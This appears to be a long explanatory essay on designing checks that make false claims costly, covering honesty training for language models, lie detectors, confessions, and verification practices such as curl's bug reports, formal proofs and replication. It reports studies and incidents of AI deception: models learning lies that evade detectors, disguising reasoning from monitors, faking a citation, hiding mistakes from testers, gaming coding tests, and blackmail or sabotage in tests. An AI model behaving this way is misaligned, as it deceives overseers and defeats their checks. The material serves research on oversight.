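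Suppose a bluff earns a reward of 0.5 and a working counterexample earns 1. If the model's counterexamples work 40% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.4 on average. A group of four bluffs and four honest attempts then averages 0.45, so the bluffs score above average and become more common. If the counterexamples worked 70% of the time, the same training step would make honest attempts more common. This is the payoff inequality with no chance of exposure, where G is 0.5 and H is the average reward for an honest attempt.

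The rule did well in seven sets of experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When honest attempts earned more than bluffs at the start, no run ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as 20% honesty or less. But once all eight answers are bluffs, they all earn the same, and nothing pushes the model back towards honesty. The model learns only from the rewards its answers receive, so raising the reward for honesty has no effect if it never gives an honest answer.

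Rewards for one question also affect how models answer others. Learning to approve correct programs at first made the models approve buggy ones too, while raising the reward for bug reports made them less likely to approve correct ones. When honest attempts earned three times as much reward as bluffs, the share of correct programs that two models called correct fell from 80% and 74% to 45% and 52% after 100 steps. A designer therefore cannot simply keep raising the reward for bug reports.

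A real checker also preserved honesty better than a random reward with the same initial average. In one set of logic puzzles, honest attempts initially earned 5% less reward than bluffs. All four runs with a real checker slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. In four comparison runs, a lottery decided whether an honest verdict earned its reward. The average reward was the same at the start, but honesty collapsed in all four. Unlike the lottery, the checker gave more reward as the model's evidence improved.

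Training changed what the bluffing models reported, but they still contained the information needed for an honest report. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't. They then applied it to ten models that had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

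### Training against a small checker

A designer can also train the checker and the claimant together. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. Each round had two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions under an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.

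The next verifier then trains on solutions from all earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could base the rewards on whether a solution was correct as well as on the verifier's score.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that passed. Verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round, though each attack ran for only 8,000 steps. Some attacks still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover, however, did not become harder to fool, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes.

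Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. For comparison, they trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors had trouble judging them. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round and ended up as easy as those the model wrote before training. The prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

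The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. The researchers describe the pilot that produced this result as potentially flawed, but the result fits GPT-4's piece-by-piece grading of the solutions, which showed the mistakes becoming fewer and better hidden. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model given two different instructions, so a company that deployed the helpful one would also be deploying a model trained to write wrong solutions that look right.

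The experiment assigned each prover its role, so it doesn't show whether a model free to choose would give up lying. Kenton and colleagues' debate training comes closer to testing this, because their solver could earn reward honestly or dishonestly, and having an opponent stopped it from learning to impersonate the judge.

### Lies that escape the check

The main objection to all such training is that it penalizes only the lies that are caught. If the checker misses some kinds of lie, those still earn reward and training makes them more common. The developer ends up with a model whose remaining lies are the ones the checker misses. Whether this happens depends first on the checker's soundness. A sound checker never accepts a false claim, so it leaves no successful lies to reinforce, but most checkers do accept some false claims.

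Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the objection with a lie detector based on a model's internal activity. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks about awkward information the assistant has, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. Simulated labellers scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. They then trained the model on a reward fitted to the labellers' preferences.

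Taking those values at face value, if the detector catches a share t of lies, a typical lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. The truth should therefore pay better once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Cundy and Gleave got a different result:

| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught before training | Average value of a typical lie | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
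| From its own attempts | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| From its own attempts | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| From ready-made pairs of replies | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the first row, the truth was worth more than three times as much as a typical lie, and the model still lied almost every time. It had learned to tell the kinds of lie the detector missed, so the average catch rate was much higher than p for this model.

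With a good enough detector, the model mostly told the truth. Cundy and Gleave think this is because successful lies had become too rare for the reward to reflect them. The model also lied less when it learned from ready-made pairs, because it could not try many versions of a lie to see which succeeded. Penalizing the model for drifting from its honest starting point reduced lying too. Against a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies. So some of the honesty was there before training and survived because the penalty limited how much training changed the model.

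These protections might weaken in more capable systems, which need fewer examples to learn that a certain kind of lie is rewarded. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* by repeating the experiment on models with one billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies before training, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's replies and 14% of the largest model's. With weaker detectors, the learned reward favoured undetected lies more strongly in larger models, which is consistent with this concern. The larger models still lied less, at least partly because they were more honest before the reward-based stage of training.

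This is encouraging, but 14% is still one reply in seven, and the team ran few experiments at the largest size. It also limited how far every model could drift, and tested no models that reason at length before answering. A high catch rate sometimes came with many false alarms. When the detector had learned from other models' writing, it flagged more than half of an eight-billion-parameter model's truthful replies at its most sensitive settings.

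*Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. It leaves the harder case of models trained against the detectors for later work. Models can also learn to evade monitors that read their written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and others in which penalising plans to cheat led the model to disguise its reasoning.

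Even a sound check can move lying to the answers it doesn't cover. The program that tested counterexamples for Bottman and Oblomkov worked, but the models that collapsed stopped offering counterexamples. A check can also cover the form of the evidence but miss its origin. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that found the right answer but could not supply the web citation the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload.

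### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, tries to avoid this problem by not penalising the lie. After its main answer, the model writes a second output describing its own conduct. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps any reward it gained through misconduct. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in.

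The case for confessions rests on which output is easiest to produce. When a good answer to the main question is hard to find, a model may earn reward more easily with one that only looks good. An honest confession is usually easier to produce than a false one, because the model only has to describe what it just did, while a cover story has to be invented and fit the record. In the payoff inequality, a false confession lowers the payoff by c and adds no gain G, because the main reward doesn't depend on the confession.

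The argument depends on the grader recognising at least some false confessions. If it can't, a plausible denial gets as much reward as an admission. The model must also have detected its own mistake, because otherwise an honest confession will omit it.

According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. However, OpenAI chose its tests to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, not dishonesty in the confession. The model it used, GPT-5-Thinking, also confessed quite well before any special training. Training made the confessions more likely to describe the specific misbehaviour each test was designed to provoke, but there was little blatant lying to remove. The results are therefore better evidence that a model will admit misconduct when doing so carries no penalty than that the reward taught it to.

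Training models to admit mistakes that can be checked may make them more honest about things that are much harder to check. *Split Personality Training* also describes self-report fine-tuning, which teaches a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training had not covered. Few other results show honesty carrying over in this way.

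Models can also confess to faults they don't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments on 14 models with implanted quirks. The rate of confession varied greatly with the quirk and with how the researchers phrased the question. A comparison model with no implanted quirk still gave a detailed, sinister-sounding confession, and most of its details followed from the wording of the question. A judge should therefore treat a confession as a lead. Anyone can check a model's claim that it altered a test file by looking at the file, but there may be nothing to inspect if the model claims to have a secret goal.

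### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

A weak check in training can cause harm well beyond the task it was meant to cover. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to pass coding tests by cheating. The models then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

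Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to pass without solving the problem. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. They then put it in unrelated situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misconduct in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed also behaved better. In this experiment, at least, checking code reliably also improved behavior in situations the check didn't cover.

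A developer who can't close every loophole can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this task. Jose and Stastny's model still cheated when told this, but in unrelated situations it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. That suggests the spread of bad behavior to other situations depends on the model learning cheating as a form of wrongdoing. The method may not be dependable, since another replication, by Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit.

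Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented this kind of cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The model's stated views poorly predicted how later training would change it, so asking a model about its values is a weak substitute for testing its conduct.

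### When nobody is checking

Developers most want to know whether a model that learned honesty under checks stays honest without them. Bottman and Oblomkov come close to testing this. They trained a model on hard logic puzzles with rewards only for verified answers, then moved it to a scheme that also rewarded bluffs. In three runs, it ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained under the second scheme from the start. But the checker stayed on throughout, and the first stage had made the model good enough at the puzzles that honesty still earned slightly more reward than bluffing. The result shows that early training can make honesty the better-rewarded choice later, but it doesn't show whether honesty lasts once it is no longer rewarded.

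Other evidence suggests that models can learn to behave well only in the settings where people check. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of helpful chat and computer code with hidden security holes. Training on such code alone makes these models give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. With the helpful chat mixed in, the models passed the standard tests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as code, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, and GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%.

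Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the one used in training could still bring the misconduct back, even if they had the opposite meaning. These models learned by imitating examples, not from rewards. The misconduct was less common, though still present, when training more closely resembled the kind AI companies use.

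According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol many times added instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. A clean test result may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned about tests, though the disclosure doesn't establish that penalties for exposed mistakes caused the behaviour.

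A developer should therefore run tests that resemble the training tasks in format and subject, as well as the standard ones, and keep making random checks after release. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping at least one monitor out of training, so that the model cannot adapt to it. Even the detector that their model had learned to evade was of some use. Many of the lies that got past it scored as noticeably more suspicious than truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

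## Testing whether a task allows cheap refutation

Bottman and Oblomkov could reward honest bug reports because a program could run each counterexample. Anyone who wants the same protection on another task has to find out what that task offers a challenger. Five questions are enough for a first look:

1. Can the claimant state the claim so that both sides agree what would refute it?
2. Is there a short certificate, or a breakdown of the claim that survives a few errors?
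3. Can the judge check one exposed flaw alone, without following the rest of the argument?
4. Does the challenger have the same evidence as the claimant?
5. Does exposure come before the claimant has banked the gain?

A claimant who can redefine the claim after each challenge never has to concede. They can do this with "this program is insecure" but not with "this file makes the program write outside its memory." If it's unclear whether a claim is specific enough to prevent this, the judge can ask the claimant, before checking begins, to name a result that would make them withdraw it.

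The two factors of 8,051 are a certificate that it is not prime, because anyone can check them by multiplying. Most claims outside mathematics have no certificate. The next best thing is a breakdown with low sensitivity, meaning that the claim would still hold if a few of its parts were false. If 66 papers are listed in support of a claim and 50 would be enough, the claim can be false only if at least 17 of them don't support it. A challenger who checks one at random then has about a one in four chance, or better, of finding a false part.

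An exposed flaw is most useful if a judge can check it without checking anything else. To reject the claim that 91 is prime, for example, a judge only has to confirm that 7 × 13 is 91. But a judge who is told that clause 14 of a contract is unenforceable may have to read the other clauses and a good deal of case law, which is nearly as much work as ruling on the whole contract.

Challengers also need access to the evidence. An outsider who cannot see a company's accounts can only remark that the profits look odd. The false claim also has to be exposed before the claimant has spent the money it brought in.

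A task doesn't need good answers to all five questions, because the mechanisms have different requirements. A formal proof needs an agreed statement and serves as its own certificate, but it doesn't need a challenger with inside knowledge. A commitment must contain a message that settles the matter once the claimant opens it, and the opening date must come before the payoff. Random checks of a committed record also require every lie to leave many false entries.

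The dispute game over a computation doesn't need a certificate, but both sides need the same program and inputs, and the judge must be able to run a single step. Debate has the most requirements: an agreed question, shared evidence, a final point that the judge can settle and, unless the debaters can write out their whole argument, a way of dividing it into parts that still works despite errors. When a false claim is exposed late, fines and bans can make up for the delay, but only if the claimant has something to lose.

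### Memory bugs and the crash detector

Security reports about memory errors in software do well on all five questions. A program written in C might set aside 64 bytes for a name and then copy 80 bytes into that space. The extra 16 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes can sometimes take control of the program. Often nothing visible happens, so a maintainer who only reads a report may struggle to tell a real error from an invented one.

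The maintainer can expose the error by rebuilding the program with AddressSanitizer, a free tool that puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and checks the program's reads and writes. If the program touches a forbidden zone, the tool stops it and prints the line of code responsible. The certificate is a file that triggers the error, sent by the person reporting the bug. The maintainer opens this file in the rebuilt program and sees whether the program stops.

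Carlini and colleagues claim that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They cite the 112 Firefox reports, all of which proved real, and had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. "Perfectly" is a little strong on this evidence. If 2.6% of a process's bug reports were false, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing 112 real ones in a row.

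The detector also shows only that the error happens with this particular file. An attacker may have no way to get such a file to a program in everyday use, which affects how serious the bug is, so experts still have to judge severity. Professional reviewers who examined 198 of Claude's reports gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, calls this result impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code.

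Anthropic reports that by 2 November 2026 outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate bugs and judged 94.2% of those valid. Valid bugs include ones that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because programs rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure, and maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 bugs it had reported. The choice of expert also matters, since Garrity found that maintainers rated far fewer of the bugs Claude had identified as serious than Claude did.

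### Bug reports without a demonstration

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations, so a hole in it would be valuable to an attacker. In 2019 the project began paying people who found one. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. But about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% identified a real vulnerability. The rate had once been about one in six, as Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports from a talk that Stenberg gave.

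Anyone can get a frightening bug report from a chatbot in about a minute. Refuting one took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. Even with only three people spending half an hour each per report, 20 reports took 30 person-hours and yielded one real vulnerability. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

The payoff inequality helps explain why exposure did not deter the senders. curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Suppose a false report takes a dollar's worth of effort and would earn $500 if accepted. With no penalty, sending it is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 99.8%. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people who send bad ones, but Stenberg points out that they can open a new account the next week. Many senders also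 seemed to believe they were helping, and a fine or ban does little to deter people who think their claim is true.

One report from May 2025 even came with an apparent demonstration. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included attack code and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Brockmeier recounts that Stenberg wasted far too much time on the report. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Because pasted output is only text, a judge has to run the demonstration rather than read it.

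The curl team tried milder remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, and banned users came back under new names. One week in January, the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

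By April the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI. Nearly all the reporters were still using AI. It is hard to say which change helped, because curl had ended the payments and moved its reporting to GitHub and back, and the models had also improved. Early in February Stenberg thought ending the payments might not make much difference, which points towards the improvement in the models. In October Stenberg added that producing a working demonstration used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two".

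Other projects require the demonstration. Since March 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has paid only for reports with a simple test case that others can reproduce, for example with AddressSanitizer, according to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). GitHub's *Raising the bar* treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what an attacker could do. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) proposed telling people who report Linux kernel bugs to test a demonstration thoroughly, and to question seriously whether the bug is real if their tool cannot produce one. *VEGA*, a proposal for publishing Linux bugs found by AI, would attach a crash log and a minimal program that triggers the bug.

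With such a rule, a false report takes more work to support than to refute. Without it, someone can invent a memory bug in a minute, and the team spends at least 90 minutes on it. With it, the sender has to supply a file that crashes the real program, and may never find one because none exists. A maintainer can run the file in a minute or two, or leave a script to do it. An honest reporter has usually crashed the program already while looking for the bug. Stenberg explains that the team needs a demonstration anyway, so a reporter who leaves it out passes that work on to the team.

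A report that curl received on 15 September 2026 shows how well this can work. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found that a malicious server could run its own code on a curl user's computer. She included a Docker image, a package with everything needed to reproduce the attack, and within hours the team confirmed the bug, one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A team that receives a package from a stranger should run it on an isolated machine and build curl itself from the official source, since the package could contain a doctored copy.

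Some real bugs are hard to demonstrate, such as one that appears only when two events happen within a millionth of a second of each other. A team that refused to read reports without a demonstration would miss these bugs. Mozilla instead gives reports without credible evidence a much lower priority, which saves its team time and still lets honest reporters submit bugs they can't demonstrate.

### The dispute that a demonstration leaves open

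Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on what the software promises its users, so a crash alone isn't enough to show that it is one. In May 2026 curl received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the last an ordinary bug, as Stenberg explains. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on a review and reported 22 issues, and curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

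The team relies on judgement to rate severity. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses four levels and rejects CVSS, a standard scoring formula, as broken. The team rated Tong's bug high but not critical because an attack would need an upload of about the right size to a malicious server, knowledge of the victim's processor and a particular arrangement of memory. An expert could weigh these conditions differently without making a mistake that a third party could identify.

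When reporters misjudge a bug's severity, they tend to overstate it. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. But curl's maintainers, who judge the reports, also have an interest in the outcome, because every confirmed vulnerability means more work for them. It also means that security teams around the world have to install updates, which Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, thinks curl should take into account. In February 2026, a reporter formally disputed the project's refusal to list a bug in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for the first time.

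Since 26 October curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can argue with the team's assessment. This adds challengers on both sides. The team made the change mainly to reduce its workload, because true reports also take time and a rule against false ones doesn't reduce that work. By late spring the team was receiving more than one report a day, and it stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August.

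### Proved software

Suppose a maintainer claims that a program has no memory errors. One crash could refute this, but a thousand runs without one would not establish it, so the maintainer needs a proof. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) gave one for the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of C. They used a proof assistant to show that the code matches a formal description of what it should do, which rules out errors like copying 80 bytes into a space for 64.

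The theorem applies to a model of the machine. The team assumed that the compiler translates C correctly, that the hardware works as intended, and that about 600 lines of low-level code outside the proof are correct. The model also has no clock, so even if the proof is valid, an attacker may be able to work out a password from how long an operation takes. In January 2018 researchers published two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which use timing differences inside processors to read other programs' secrets.

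Proved programs can also fail where they meet unproved ones. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested three systems of cooperating computers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, mostly in the code that connects the proved part to the operating system, and no errors in the proved protocols. A tester who wants to refute the claim that a whole system is correct should therefore look first at the places where proved code meets unproved code.

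A judge can make a claim's assumptions easier to attack by having the claimant list each one as a separate claim. If one assumption is that a processor doesn't leak keys through timing, someone with that processor can test it, and a working attack would refute the assumption. If nobody finds an attack, it remains unproven.

### A plan that works and a plan that is best

Optimisation has a similar split, because a plan can be easy to check while the claim that no other plan beats it is hard to check. Suppose a workshop makes a profit of 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. Each table or chair takes an hour on the saw. A table takes two hours to assemble and a chair takes one. The workshop has 40 hours of saw time and 60 hours of assembly time each week. A consultant recommends making 20 tables and 20 chairs a week, for a profit of 100.

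The owner can quickly confirm that the plan uses exactly 40 and 60 hours. To show that no plan earns more, the consultant adds the two limits together. For x tables and y chairs,

(x + y) + (2x + y) = 3x + 2y ≤ 40 + 60 = 100

and 3x + 2y is the profit. Nobody has to trust the consultant's software, or even know what it did. The same trick works for any problem of this type that has a best plan, a type known as linear programming, though the limits usually need multiplying by suitable numbers before adding. Those numbers are the certificate.

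Delivery routes are a harder case. If a firm claims to have found the shortest route through 200 towns, a rival can refute it by producing a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up the distances on each route. But a rival's failure to find one proves little, and no known method always gives a short proof that no shorter route exists. Experts can sometimes prove this, but it can take a lot of computation. In 2006 a team that included William Cook used about 136 years of processor time to solve a problem of this kind with 85,900 points.

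The firm can usually make a weaker claim that is easier to check. If its route is 1,030 kilometres long and it can prove that no route is shorter than 1,000, it can promise that its route is at most 3% longer than the shortest possible, and few customers need more. The customer should still check the distances, because the proof assumes they are correct.

### Quotations and data that others can rerun

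A judge who has the source can check a quotation with a text search. An accurate but misleading quotation takes slightly more work to refute. If a film poster quotes a critic as calling the film "remarkable", a challenger can produce the full sentence, in which the critic called it "a remarkable failure", and the judge needs no expertise to see the problem. A paraphrase is harder to refute because readers can disagree about what a chapter implies, so a judge should ask for the exact words and the page.

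Others can rerun a data analysis if they have the data and the calculations. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the figure until Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) then showed in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* that one formula had left out five countries. When they restored the omitted data and changed the weighting, average growth was 2.2% a year.

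Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong, since anyone could check it in the spreadsheet. But they defended their weighting, and rerunning the calculation can't settle that disagreement. The correction also came three years after the paper had begun to influence public debate. A journal could have made the same check possible before publication by asking for the spreadsheet with the manuscript.

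Rerunning an analysis doesn't show that the data are real, but open data make a forgery easier to spot. In 2021 the blog Data Colada examined a 2012 experiment on honesty in which drivers had supposedly reported their mileage to an insurer. Real annual mileages bunch around a typical value, but these were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none higher. The bloggers concluded that somebody had made the numbers up. They could check because other researchers had posted the data the year before. A more careful forger would have produced a more natural spread, so a judge with a lot at stake should also ask where the numbers came from.

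### Results that another laboratory can repeat

In principle, a laboratory can test another's result by following the same recipe and seeing whether it gets the same outcome. In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. The recipe used common ingredients and took only a few days, so laboratories around the world tried it. Within about a month they had found more ordinary explanations, including an impurity, for what the team had seen.

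Replication is usually slow. Errington, Denis, Perfito and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50 from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it from the paper alone, and for 32% of them the original researchers gave no help or did not reply.

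A failed replication is also weaker evidence against a claim than a multiplication that shows the claimed product is wrong. Suppose a replication finds a real effect 80% of the time and appears to find a nonexistent one 5% of the time. Failure is then 4.75 times as likely (0.95/0.20) if the effect isn't real as if it is. A judge who was 80% confident in the original claim should still be about 46% confident after one failure, 15% after two and 4% after three. The original team can also blame the other laboratory's technique, and may be right.

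If the original team approves the replication plan before anyone sees a result, that excuse is much less convincing. A funder can also require researchers to deposit their protocols, raw data and samples, and can hold back part of the grant until another laboratory has repeated the main experiment. Drug regulators go further and require trials before a company can sell a new drug. This delays honest companies too, but a company making a false claim can't earn anything from patients unless the drug gets through the trials.

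The table shows the answers to the five questions for these tasks. Many entries depend on a condition a designer can arrange, such as publishing the data or paying only after verification.

| Claim | Agreed refutation? | Certificate or sturdy breakdown? | Can the judge check one flaw alone? | Does the challenger have the evidence? | Exposure before the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This program has a memory bug | Yes, if the triggering file causes no error | Yes, the file | Yes | Yes, if the source code is open | Yes, if payment follows the check |
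| The bug is severe | Partly, since experts weigh conditions differently | Rarely | Partly | Partly, since few know how people use the program | Yes, if payment follows the rating |
| The code meets its formal description | Yes | Yes, the proof | Yes | Yes, if the code and proof are public | Yes, if the buyer checks first |
| The proved program is safe on a real machine | Yes, a working attack | No | Yes | Partly, since chip designs are often secret | Often not |
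| This plan is best (linear programming) | Yes, a better plan | Yes, the multipliers | Yes | Yes, if the client shares the figures | Yes, if the client checks first |
| This route is the shortest | Yes, a shorter route | Sometimes, at great cost | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| This quotation is genuine | Yes | Yes, the passage | Yes | Yes, if the source is accessible | Yes, if an editor checks first |
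| This analysis supports the conclusion | For the arithmetic, but less so for the choice of method | Partly, the data and code | Usually | Only if the claimant shares them | Yes, if reviewers rerun it |
| This laboratory result is real | Partly, since replications can fail by chance | Sometimes, several independent replications | Partly | Rarely without the original team's help | Only if payment or sale waits |

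## Claims that remain cheap to sustain

A laboratory that doubts another's result can at least try to repeat it, but there is often no way to test a promise, a forecast for the year 2100 or a verdict on a novel. Such claims fail at least one of the five questions about a task, so a false one can take almost no effort to sustain, however many people challenge it.

### What someone would have done

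A judge can ask a claimant to name a result that would make them withdraw a claim, but the claimant may name one that will never occur. Brown and McCormick ran into this problem in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) while designing a betting market that gives traders extra influence for revealing their reasons. In one example, a trader supports launching a satellite and promises to reconsider if somebody proves that the Earth is flat. The promise may be sincere, but it is useless. Another trader falsely promises to reconsider if water turns out to freeze at −10°C. The freezing point has no bearing on their opinion, but nobody will catch the lie because water freezes at 0°C.

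If a trader breaks a conditional promise after the condition is met, everyone can see it. But as long as the condition isn't met, nobody can know what the trader would have done, so the promise can't be refuted even though both sides agree on what would refute it.

Brown and McCormick considered a "doubt" contract, in which a second trader bets that the first won't follow through. This pays a challenger to look for insincerity, but it can't catch the lie about water, because the condition never holds. They therefore also limited the bonus to conditions that become less likely after the trader names them. A promise to reconsider if the Earth is flat then earns nothing. But the market now rewards traders only when the condition becomes less likely, which is when nobody can tell whether they meant their promise. A rich trader could also bid up a false condition, promise to reconsider if it holds,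 and collect the bonus when the price falls back. Brown and McCormick did not find a version of the market that achieved their aims and withstood manipulation.

For people and companies, a binding contract is usually better than a statement of intent. Suppose a drug company says it would withdraw a drug if a trial showed harm. It can deposit money with a third party, who pays it to patients if the trial shows harm and the company keeps selling the drug. The company can lose the money only if the trial takes place, so it should not control whether the trial happens.

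Language models are easier to test because a tester can run the same model again under different conditions. Suppose a model rejects a loan application listing an income of £25,000, and its explanation is that it would have approved one listing £30,000. The tester can change the figure and resubmit the application. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that this requires a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one. The paper found that models' claims about what would change their decisions are unreliable, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help to predict what they will do when the input changes. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can improve a prediction and still often be wrong.

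The size of the change in a counterfactual explanation also matters, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures it. A model that says it would have approved the loan for a millionaire is probably right, but the change is so large that the claim is of little use.

Testers can only re-run situations they can stage. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when requests resembled the training data. A model's claim about what it would do with real power is therefore much harder to test than its claim about a loan.

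### No hidden flaw

The existential claim "this program has a flaw" means that at least one input makes the program fail, while the universal claim "this program has no flaw" means that every input is safe. One bad input proves the existential claim and refutes the universal one, but no single input can refute the existential claim or prove the universal one. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but the challenger has to find it, so refutation can be harder than it looks.

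*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a refutation is easy to check but very hard to find. A table has 2^100 rows, each containing 100 random zeros and ones, and the claimant says that no row consists entirely of zeros. A challenger can refute this by pointing to an all-zero row, and the judge then has to read only 100 digits. But the rows are unrelated, so the challenger can do no better than try them in turn. A computer that had checked a billion rows a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 0.03% of them. About 63% of such tables contain at least one all-zero row, so the claim is more likely to be false than true, but the challenger has no practical way to refute it.

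A programmer can hide a flaw in the same way. A login program could let in anyone whose password hashes to a value stored in the code. Testers who try passwords will never guess the right one. Giving challengers the source code helps a great deal, because someone who reads it will see the odd line. Giving them a neural network helps much less, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code.

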